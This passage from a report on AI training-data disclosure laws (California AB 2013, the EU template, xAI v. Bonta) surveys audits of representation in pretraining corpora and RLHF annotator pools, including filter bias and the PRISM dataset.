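2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, as a range or estimate if necessary
4. the types of data points
5. whether any data are under copyright, trademark or patent, or all are in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
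9. any cleaning, processing or other changes, and the reason for them
10. the period of collection, and whether it continues
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether development involved synthetic data.

Several of these items need only a yes or a no. An earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law requires a summary of all the datasets together and, as the business news site PYMNTS points out, doesn't specify how detailed it must be.

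The largest developers took the lenient reading. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that neither names a specific dataset. Both list broad categories, such as public information, data from partners, data from users or human evaluators, and synthetic data. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's document also covers its systems as a group, so readers can't tell which data went into which model. These disclosures may well satisfy the law, but anyone who follows the industry could have written most of what they contain.

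### xAI v. Bonta

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argues that its knowledge of datasets is a trade secret, and that forcing it to publish this knowledge would unconstitutionally take its property without compensation. It also argues that the law compels speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and is unconstitutionally vague.

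On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. The free-speech question depends largely on how strict a test the court applies. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and a closely tailored law. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. To regulate commercial speech, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary.

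Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, may want to know whether a model learned from medical texts. Bernal also rejected the vagueness argument for now, because the list of topics makes the phrase "high-level summary" clear enough and xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. But the ruling was narrow. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, and left room for evidence that high-level summaries have little value to consumers.

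The vaguer the summaries California accepts, the easier it is to argue that they are useless. If the state demanded more detail, it would have a stronger case that the summaries help consumers, but they would also come closer to revealing real trade secrets.

xAI appealed. Its opening brief, as reported in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), contends that the state has offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which isn't sufficient. Bonta replied that the law covers "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, took the state's side. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out its view that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate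 information about commercial products. A group of AI researchers also supported the state. In a brief described in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they warned that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions that inflate a model's scores.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the case, but the court's reasoning could have wider effects. LawAI, a research institute, warns that xAI's arguments would cast doubt on other AI transparency laws, including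 California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### Why developers disclose so little

xAI's main argument against disclosure is that it would reveal trade secrets. xAI says that developers spend heavily on finding good data that their rivals lack, and that a list of sources would show competitors where to find it, while consumers care only about how well a model performs. This objection is serious for an unusual source or a private deal, but much weaker for the date of a Common Crawl snapshot, which any rival can download. California's lawyers reply that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents use general categories, which suggests that a developer can comply without revealing a secret.

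Fear of lawsuits probably explains more of the silence. A company that names a website it scraped gives the website's owner evidence. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped users' comments, and AIAL found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. None of the summaries AIAL read in August mentioned a source at issue in a current lawsuit over AI training. The grades fit this explanation. Bria AI and Adobe, which build image generators largely on licensed pictures, get an A+ and a B+ for usefulness, well above the big laboratories. But these are only three summaries from two companies, and both companies advertise their licensed data, so they gain from describing those data.

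Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that the information a developer would need often doesn't exist and can't realistically be obtained. AB 412, a stricter bill than AB 2013, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. The objection is strong against AB 412, because most web pages have no reliable record of who owns them, but weak against AB 2013 and the EU template, which mostly require facts that the developer knew at the time of collection.

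### Whether disclosure changes anything

A disclosure law can fail because it requires too little, because nobody enforces it, or because nobody uses the information. AB 2013 requires too little. The EU's template is more exact, but companies have left blank some of the fields that would help outsiders most, so its weakness so far has been enforcement.

Enforcement seems to get companies to publish summaries. AIAL noticed many new ones as the August deadline arrived. In August it found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but its later list also has summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Part of the growth reflects new models. Changes in quality are harder to judge because the two counts cover different models, but the middle grades on the later list are still only a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. Companies apparently expect a thin summary to be enough, and whether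 it is may depend on what the AI Office does next. AIAL, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating compliance. Under these rules, it can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's disclosure law sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition. The state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance and enforce the disclosure law.

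The effect on behaviour is the least certain part. AIAL's usefulness score doesn't measure it, because a summary can be easy to find and understand without anyone consulting it. Popular AI considers an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, learned from one of her drawings. A summary might give her the name of a dataset and a collection period, but no list of works to search. She would have to obtain the dataset and look for the drawing herself, which is possible if the dataset is public but not if the summary says only "third-party material". A site owner who learns the name of a crawler, however, can block it the same day. If the AI Office has to choose which blank fields to pursue first, pursuing crawler names and domains would do more good than pursuing many of the other fields combined.

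### Representation and the rules for high-risk systems

Even a complete summary under either law would reveal little about whose perspectives a model has learned. The EU template sorts data by how developers obtained it, so a licensed newspaper archive and a licensed collection of romance novels go under the same heading. The closest it has to a place for languages, regions or communities is the part of the general section on "other characteristics" of the data. The closest item on California's list is the types of data points, and LawAI notes that the law doesn't require reporting on bias.

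Developers disclose least about the people who produce preference data. OpenAI's California document mentions human trainers as a source of data. The InstructGPT paper, which no law required, reported how many trainers OpenAI used, where they were mainly located, how the company chose them and how often they agreed with one another.

AB 2013 does not mention bias, which has helped the state in court. xAI claimed that California wanted to expose "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and thereby influence models' output. Bernal answered that the phrase came from a trade union federation's arguments for the bill, and that nothing in the law suggested such a plan. A law that required developers to report which political or cultural views dominate their data would be harder to defend as a neutral demand for facts, at least in the United States.

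The EU does have a rule about representation, but for a different class of products. The EU AI Act's *Article 10* applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. It requires the developer to manage several matters in a way that suits the system's purpose:

- the design choices, how the data were collected and where they came from, including the original purpose of any personal data
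- preparation of the data, such as labelling and cleaning
- assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent
- whether suitable data exist in sufficient quantity, and what is missing
- possible biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and measures against them.

The duty to state assumptions is useful because it lets others question them. For example, the developer of the résumé tool that Suresh and Guttag describe would have had to write down the assumption that past ratings measure a technician's ability, and a colleague could then have asked whether they do.

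Article 10 also requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom it will be used. They must also suit the place and setting where it will be used. A developer can meet these requirements by combining several datasets, so a skewed one is acceptable if others make up for it. The article sets no numerical threshold. In the three-country example, country C has 30% of the intended users but supplies 10% of the judgements. If those judgements went into a high-risk system, the developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether 10% was sufficient.

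The technical standards meant to make such requirements workable are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites this delay and national authorities' slow preparations as reasons for changing the timetable. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules apply from August 2028. Even then, Article 10 doesn't oblige developers to publish their analysis. Outsiders who want to know whose writing or judgements went into a model will mostly have to study the data themselves, if the developer has released them.

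## Whose writing a text corpus contains

A pretraining corpus is too large to read, so anyone who wants to know whose writing it contains has to count something, such as languages, countries, dialects or authors, and compare the count with a target population.

### Choosing the target population

A corpus can be representative only of a particular population, such as the speakers of a language, the model's intended users, or everyone the model affects, and the same corpus can suit one of these and fail another. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimate that servers in the United States host 51.3% of the pages in C4, an English corpus that Google made from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. They also estimate that India has only 3.4% as many pages in it as the United States. This shortage hardly matters for a product sold only to Americans, but it is a serious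 gap for a model meant for English speakers everywhere, because India has the second-largest English-speaking population in the world. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, conclude that there is no truly general-purpose corpus.

People who are affected by a model but don't use it are the easiest to forget. If a hospital uses a model to summarise what patients said, the users are doctors, but patients can be harmed when the model misinterprets their dialect.

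Once the developer has chosen a population, a group's representation ratio is its share of the corpus divided by its share of that population, so 1 is parity. For example, FineWeb2, a Hugging Face corpus that covers over a thousand languages but excludes English, has 26.5 million Slovak documents. That is about 0.6% of the corpus, based on the language counts in *Apertus* (2025), the report on the Swiss model. Some five million people speak Slovak, or 0.06% of the world's population, so the ratio is nearly 10. A company building a chatbot for Slovakia would learn little from this figure. Its target population is Slovaks, so it needs to know whether Slovaks wrote the documents and, if so, which Slovaks.

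### Counting languages, countries, dialects and authors

The share of English on the web is uncertain. W3Techs (2026), a service that surveys web technology, found English on 49.7% of the websites whose language it knows. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates that about 20% of web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese. Part of the gap probably arises because W3Techs counts websites and OBDILCI counts pages, and a website with versions in seven languages is one site but many pages. The choice of unit also affects how varied a corpus appears. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the domains in OpenWebText, a corpus of pages that were popular on the forum site Reddit, supply 75% of its documents.

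Auditors count the languages in a corpus with a language identifier, a program that predicts which language a text is in. Identifiers do well on clean text but much worse on web text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, labelled by volunteers. Its score, out of 100, combines how often a label is right with how much of each language the program finds. GlotLID, the identifier behind FineWeb2, scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text, counting only the languages it covers. The best score on the web text was 79.3, from a program that covers fewer languages. Identifiers may do even worse in practice, because the researchers used existing ones to find pages for the volunteers, so text that those programs miss was unlikely to be in the test.

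For many small languages, religious writing is almost the only text available for training a language identifier, so the identifier tends to pick out religious pages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which introduced the corpus of that name, reports that 1,320 of the corpus's 1,868 language-script combinations get more than half their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A developer who only counted languages would think the coverage was good, even though the text may include almost nothing that speakers write to each other.

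Texts are harder to count by country than by language. The ending of a web address is a poor guide. Common Crawl notes that .com and .net belong to no region, and 55% of the addresses in one of its 2025 crawls had such generic endings. The server's location, which Dodge and colleagues used for C4, gives the wrong country when a website is hosted abroad, so their figure for India may be too low. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied English-language websites that have a page about their creators. Country endings located 10.38% of these sites, while a program that reads place names located 63.2%, and a manual check suggested that 91% of the program's country labels were correct. But *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) warns that such programs miss many places and work best on formal text, so they are likely to undercount people who write casually.

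Dataset documentation often doesn't show whose writing a corpus contains. In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) examined 13,462 records of language datasets from research papers and could not establish which country's people were represented in 74.0% of them. A label such as "Spanish" doesn't distinguish Spain from Peru. The location of a dataset's creators doesn't reliably show whom it represents either. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, most datasets about the country were produced entirely by institutions elsewhere. Egyptian institutions helped produce only 11% of the datasets about Egypt. Where researchers do know the origin, a region's share can be tiny. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites the finding of Longpre and colleagues that South American sources average less than 0.2% of text, speech and video data. South America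 has about 5% of the world's population, so the ratio of its data share to its population share is below 0.04.

Dialects are even harder to identify, because their speakers share most of their words with everyone else. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier built from tweets to search 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. The classifier assigned to this variety 0.0009% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, which has only educational pages, and 0.18% of those in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered. The number of speakers is uncertain, but if they made up just 2% of a model's intended users, the ratio of the variety's share of RedPajama-v2 to its speakers' share of users would be 0.09.

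Deas and colleagues also asked three native speakers to read pages that the classifier had picked out of C4. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages to which the classifier had given a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those above 90%, so the classifier was least reliable where it was most confident. Many of the pages it got wrong were lists of search terms or of rappers' names. Of the pages that did have features of the dialect, the readers thought that 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The classifier must also miss some genuine text, but these errors suggest that native speakers wrote even less of the corpus than the counts indicate.

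The most direct evidence about authors is what they write about themselves. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites from crawls between 2020 and 2023 and paired each site's "about" page with another of its pages. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among the individuals, 77.7% named at least one role, such as teacher or mother, and the largest occupational group was arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. The researchers did not try to identify race or gender, which people state less often and a program could easily get wrong. The method also leaves out everyone who writes on other people's sites, including most members of forums.

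### Who is missing before any filter runs

People drop out of a corpus in stages, and an auditor who looks only at the finished corpus can't tell at which stage they dropped out. The first stage is internet access. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates that 2.2 billion people, over a quarter of the world's population, were offline in 2025.

Many people who are online publish little. Gururangan and colleagues review the evidence on sources that developers have long treated as good writing. Wikipedia's editors have always had a gender imbalance, few of them come from rural areas, and a small number of people write most of the site. As of 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were under 30. Their votes decided which pages went into the training data for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that North America and Western Europe account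 for a large share of Wikipedia's articles about places, while much of Africa has few.

A text corpus can also contain writing produced by machines. The largest source in C4 is Google's patent site, and over a tenth of the patents there come from offices that require filings in a language other than English. Dodge and colleagues point out that much of that text is probably machine-translated.

A crawler reaches only part of what people publish. It typically finds pages by following links, and it has to choose which to fetch first. The Common Crawl archive for October 2026 has 2.16 billion pages, a small part of the web. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) cites research showing that crawlers' choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites that belong to institutions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers and don't disclose how these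 crawlers choose pages. The EU template won't reveal this, because it covers a crawler's name but not its rules for choosing pages.

Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented in its data, and in 2024 it invited speakers of other languages to help. It aims to build a dataset representative of the open web, according to Skrenta (2026) in *Q2 2026 Update*. Even if it succeeded, the dataset would represent people in proportion to how much they publish. Owners are also increasingly withdrawing permission to use their data, most of all for higher-quality sources, according to Ortiz Suarez and colleagues.

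### What the C4 blocklist removed

Filtering is the last stage and the one developers control most. C4's developers deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step and found that it had cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. It had removed 42% of the documents that a classifier assigned to African American English and 32% of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it assigned to White-aligned English. Deas and colleagues later asked native speakers to judge the same classifier's choices. Based on those judgments, many of the documents behind the 42% were probably not in the dialect, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

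Much of what the list removed was not obscene. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual, and other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics. Terms for sexual orientation were more strongly associated with deletion than racial or ethnic terms. When the researchers read a small sample of deleted pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

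The list partly worked. The native speakers in the later study judged fewer of the dialect texts inappropriate or stereotyping in the version of C4 filtered with the list. However, they barely agreed on which texts those were, which suggests that one reader's judgment is not enough.

### A filter with unequal error rates

A removal rate counts mistaken removals together with correct ones, which can hide how often a filter is wrong. In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 50,000 are in a minority dialect, and 1% of each group is harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful documents in each group, but it also removes 2% of the harmless majority documents and 10% of the harmless dialect ones.

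| | Dialect | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Documents at the start | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Harmful documents removed | 450 of 500 | 8,550 of 9,500 |
| Harmless documents removed | 4,950 of 49,500 | 18,810 of 940,500 |
| Total removed | 5,400 (10.8%) | 27,360 (2.9%) |
| Documents left | 44,600 | 922,640 |

The filter removes the dialect's documents at nearly four times the rate of the majority's, and 92% of the dialect documents it removes are harmless. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss this, because the filter makes the right decision on 97.5% of all documents. Comparing the corpus before and after filtering would show little, because the dialect's share falls only from 5.0% to about 4.6%. To find the problem, the developer has to keep the removed documents, sample them from each group, and ask people who know the dialect to read the samples.

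Most corpora go through several filters. If three filters had these error rates and made mistakes independently, the dialect's share would drop to about 3.9%. The loss would be smaller if the filters tended to make the same mistakes.

### What counts as quality

Many filters are meant to keep good writing, so their developers must decide what good writing is. OpenAI selected text for GPT-3 (2020) using a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages. Gururangan and colleagues built a close copy of this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They then compared each newspaper's average score with facts about the school and its area.

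School newspapers from richer, better-educated and more urban places scored higher. With the other factors held constant, the score rose by one percentage point when home values doubled, when the share of adults with degrees rose by 17 points, or when the urban share of the population rose by 14 points. These effects are modest, and together the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Public schools scored slightly higher than private ones, so the scores did not simply follow wealth. An article's subject mattered far more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

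The scores agreed poorly with other standards of quality. News outlets with a poor record for accuracy scored as high as reliable ones, and among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction. The school newspapers weren't a random sample, since they all came from schools that used the same website template. Even so, one would expect this pattern from a classifier whose examples of good writing were mostly encyclopaedia entries, books and news.

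Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters, six for quality and four for English, on the websites in AboutMe. For most filters, they simulated keeping only the top 10% of pages and, separately, deleting only the bottom 10%. A filter that treated all groups alike would keep or delete about a tenth of each group's pages. The copy of GPT-3's filter kept 38% of pages by self-described correspondents and deleted 33% of those by home inspectors. The researchers had expected the filters to score organisations' professional, edited text above individuals' writing, but nearly all the filters removed more of the organisations' pages, even on the same topic. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores its pages received.

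The filters meant to keep English text showed a clearer geographical pattern. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to East Asia as a page linked to Northern Europe. Some of those pages were partly in another language, and others were in English but full of local names. Pages from Asia still had the lowest English scores after the researchers allowed for topic. A developer who wants English from the whole world should therefore be wary of a strict English filter.

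### Audits of newer corpora

Newer filters have problems similar to those of C4's and GPT-3's. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on pages from RedPajama-v2, with equal numbers in African American Language and in the English associated with White Americans. Thirteen filters gave the African American Language pages lower scores on average, which makes those pages more likely to be removed. The researchers compared average scores rather than counting deletions, so their result can't be compared with the 42% for C4. They also chose pages that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be in the relevant dialect. In C4, fewer than a third of the pages that met this threshold for African American Language had features of it, so some pages may have deserved their low scores because they were junk.

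A second test avoided this problem by using text of known origin. Most of the filters gave higher scores to transcripts of everyday conversation than to rap lyrics or tweets. Such transcripts are rare online, however, and the researchers suggest the choice of sources may matter more than the filter. If so, a developer could do more for the dialect by finding natural text and getting its speakers' consent than by adjusting a filter's threshold.

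The newest multilingual corpora cover so many languages that nobody can check them all by hand. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes one of the largest, calls judging the quality of so much text "an impossible proposition". *FineWeb2* reports that testing each language individually wasn't possible and recommends that users review the filtering. Languages with more text can also be filtered more strictly. For 20 large languages, the Apertus developers kept only the highest-scoring 10% or 33% of FineWeb2 documents, while for the others they sampled at random. A bias in the quality score would therefore affect Russian or Spanish more than Slovak.

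In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) took up the request for a review of the Slovak text. They gave a language model tools for searching the 26.5 million documents and asked it to find systematic defects, without suggesting any. Each of three runs cost under $3. For every suspected defect, the model wrote a simple rule that picks out the affected documents. A native speaker then read samples without knowing which rule had selected them.

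The biggest defect was a machine-generated content farm of 1.4 million documents on free web hosting. Its pages were long, so it made up 5.3% of the documents but 12.3% of the words. In one 2023 crawl, it made up 38.7% of the Slovak text. Most of it would have passed stricter filters. The model also detected pages labeled as Slovak that were in Czech or a mixture of the two languages. FineWeb2 has a special check for closely related languages, but applied it only where measured contamination was above 10%.

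A freely exploring agent was not essential. The same model produced more confirmed rules than in any of the three runs, at less than half the cost, when it was shown 300 documents whose language the identifier had been unsure about. The native speaker was harder to replace. One of the model's seven rules selected documents that it labelled a machine-translated content farm, but the native speaker found defects in 7% of a sample of them, compared with 8% of a random sample of the corpus. If the researchers had trusted the model, they would have discarded about 74,000 documents that were no worse than the rest.

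## Whose judgements the feedback data contain

The developer hired the annotators who produced the preference data and could have recorded who they were, whereas an auditor of a text corpus has to work out who wrote it. It is still hard to tell whose values the preference data reflect. Some ratings may not express anyone's values, an annotator's choice also depends on the instructions and the answers available, and the developer has to merge choices that conflict.

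### Whether a rating is a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should settle this last point before asking whom the annotators represent. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. When asked again months later, many give an unrelated answer. People also form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, so "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead them to different choices.

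Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. A non-attitude has no opinion behind it. A constructed preference is one the annotator put together during the task, and it carries some information. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or from careless reading. A genuine preference stays much the same when someone asks again. To tell these apart, a developer can run several tests:

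| Test | What the developer does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Shows the same item in a later session | The annotator has no real opinion |
| Framing | Rewords the item but keeps its meaning | The annotator formed the opinion on the spot |
| Order | Changes the order of the answers | The annotator picked an answer that seemed good enough |
| Interpretation | Asks several questions about one value and compares groups | Groups understand the criterion differently |

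The interpretation test detects when annotators disagree about what a word means, which the other tests miss. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, so their ratings can differ even when each annotator is perfectly consistent.

The researchers looked for inconsistent scores in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers paired very similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person in PRISM scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One annotator in PluriHarms gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's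 controls and 0 to a reworded version.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the text was identical both times. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the figures don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

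A developer who applies this filter therefore removes lenient opinions along with noise. Part of the link between leniency and inconsistency may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter could also remove more of the judgements of particular groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, though small effects remain possible. This is fairly reassuring for the large groups in PluriHarms, but much less so for small groups, or for a different pool in which, say, some annotators work in a second language and react more to rewording.

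Before using such a filter, a developer should compare removal rates by group and by opinion. In the three-country example, if the filter removed ten of the 50 annotators from country C and nobody else, C's share of the judgements would fall from 10% to about 8%. Fixing the question or asking the inconsistent annotators again costs more but keeps all the annotators. Nobody has yet shown that the filter produces a better reward model.

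Working conditions might affect ratings too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under prolonged stress may come to reward different replies. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no data. If a whole team works under the same strain, collecting more ratings from that team won't average out any effect. Preference datasets rarely include workload, breaks or what annotators had read beforehand, so an auditor usually can't check for it.

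### Who the annotators are

Representation ratios are calculated for preference data as they are for text, using judgements instead of documents. In the three-country example, country A supplies 70% of the judgements and 40% of the intended users, so its ratio is 1.75, compared with 0.67 for country B and 0.33 for country C. A user in A therefore has more than five times as much influence on the data as a user in C.

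Outsiders can make this calculation only if the developer publishes the make-up of its pool. OpenAI did so for InstructGPT in 2022. Its voluntary survey of labelers found that 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that about three quarters were under 35 and 90% had a degree. Anthropic's published pool from the same year was entirely American. Of its members, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and over 70% had a degree. Anthropic had mainly picked the most prolific workers on a crowdwork site.

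Much less is public about later pools. Chalkidis read the developers' documents for models up to GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, all of which newer models have since replaced. OpenAI had published nothing further about its annotators since InstructGPT. Anthropic wrote that it uses several companies that hire and manage data workers. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects, but didn't say whether these include preference data. None of this is enough to calculate a ratio, and the new disclosure laws don't require developers to publish more.

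*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is more hopeful, because ChatGPT users in 193 countries can now send feedback. This widens the pool of possible annotators, but is not evidence of whose feedback OpenAI uses, or how much of it.

### What the instructions add

The instructions labelers receive can affect their judgements as much as who is recruited. OpenAI told the InstructGPT labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same labeler could therefore prefer different answers at the two stages without a change in their own views. OpenAI also told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests that this is partly why the model hedged too much, even on simple questions.

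Anthropic mostly let its annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It then dropped comparisons in which the annotator had only the weakest preference, so the remaining data make the annotators seem more certain than they were. Anthropic's data contain more of the annotators' own values, and fewer of the researchers', than OpenAI's do.

### Why demographic balance is not balance of opinion

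Developers who want a fair pool of annotators usually balance it by age, gender and ethnicity, because these are easy to ask about. People who match on all three can still disagree. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The annotators also answered questionnaires about their attitudes.

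Annotators with more racist beliefs rated the five prejudiced posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did those who thought offensive speech should be unrestricted (−0.47). Those who thought hate speech does harm rated the posts as more racist (0.53). The annotators' own race had no significant link with these ratings and a small link with ratings for offensiveness, where Black annotators averaged 3.85 out of 5 and White annotators 3.59. Balancing this pool by race would hardly have changed the ratings, but recruiting people with different attitudes could have changed them a lot.

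Sap and colleagues then had 173 annotators rate a larger set of 571 posts, with six annotators per post. Conservative annotators were somewhat more likely to rate posts in African American English as offensive or racist. These effects were smaller, and in the first study such posts had produced almost no differences, so attitudes affect ratings of some kinds of text more than others. Sap and colleagues recommend that dataset creators measure annotators' attitudes with a few short questions and report the results. This is sensible for subjective tasks, but answers about politics and race need at least as much protection as demographic data.

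In the record for country C, 44 of the 50 annotators live in the capital, so the pool could mislead even if it matched the country exactly on age and gender. Suppose each annotator made 20 judgements. If those in the capital chose X in 15% of their judgements and the other six chose it in 57%, the total would be the 20% in the earlier table. But if only a fifth of the country's people live in the capital, the true national figure would be about 48%. Six people are too few to establish the 57%, so the developer would have to recruit more people outside the capital.

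### What a broader pool changes

The PRISM dataset best shows how much it matters who gives the feedback. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, then held up to six conversations, two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good and linked each rating to a coded profile of the participant.

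The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. With random samples of 100 people, the order of the top ten models was mostly noise.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. In the American sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by 100 people from the whole sample. Groups of 100 White people seemed to choose slightly better models than mixed groups did for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who weren't White. Higher average satisfaction can therefore hide a loss for a minority. Even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others.

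The pool also affects which subjects the data cover. Participants in every other region raised abortion less often than Americans did. A developer who lets annotators write the prompts should therefore calculate representation ratios for topics as well as people.

PRISM's participants all spoke English and found the work through one crowdwork site. The sample still leans White, Western and educated.

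The participants also wrote, in their own words, how an AI model should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorts all 1,500 answers by the values they mention. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and every other value in less than a quarter. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims backed by expert consensus, some wanted every side of a question so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that are "unpopular". A model that always sided with the experts would satisfy only some of these people.

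People disagreed about other traits. About 15% mentioned whether AI should seem human, of whom 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what a model may say, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Many attached conditions, such as no aggressive language unless the user asks for it, which a choice between two answers can't express. The answers were from 2023 and averaged about 40 words, and two people who sorted the same sample agreed only moderately. The percentages are best read as what came to mind first, since someone who did not mention privacy may still care about it.

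### The answers annotators can choose from

Even a perfectly representative pool of raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, everyone chooses a secular reply, and the data wrongly suggest that they agree.

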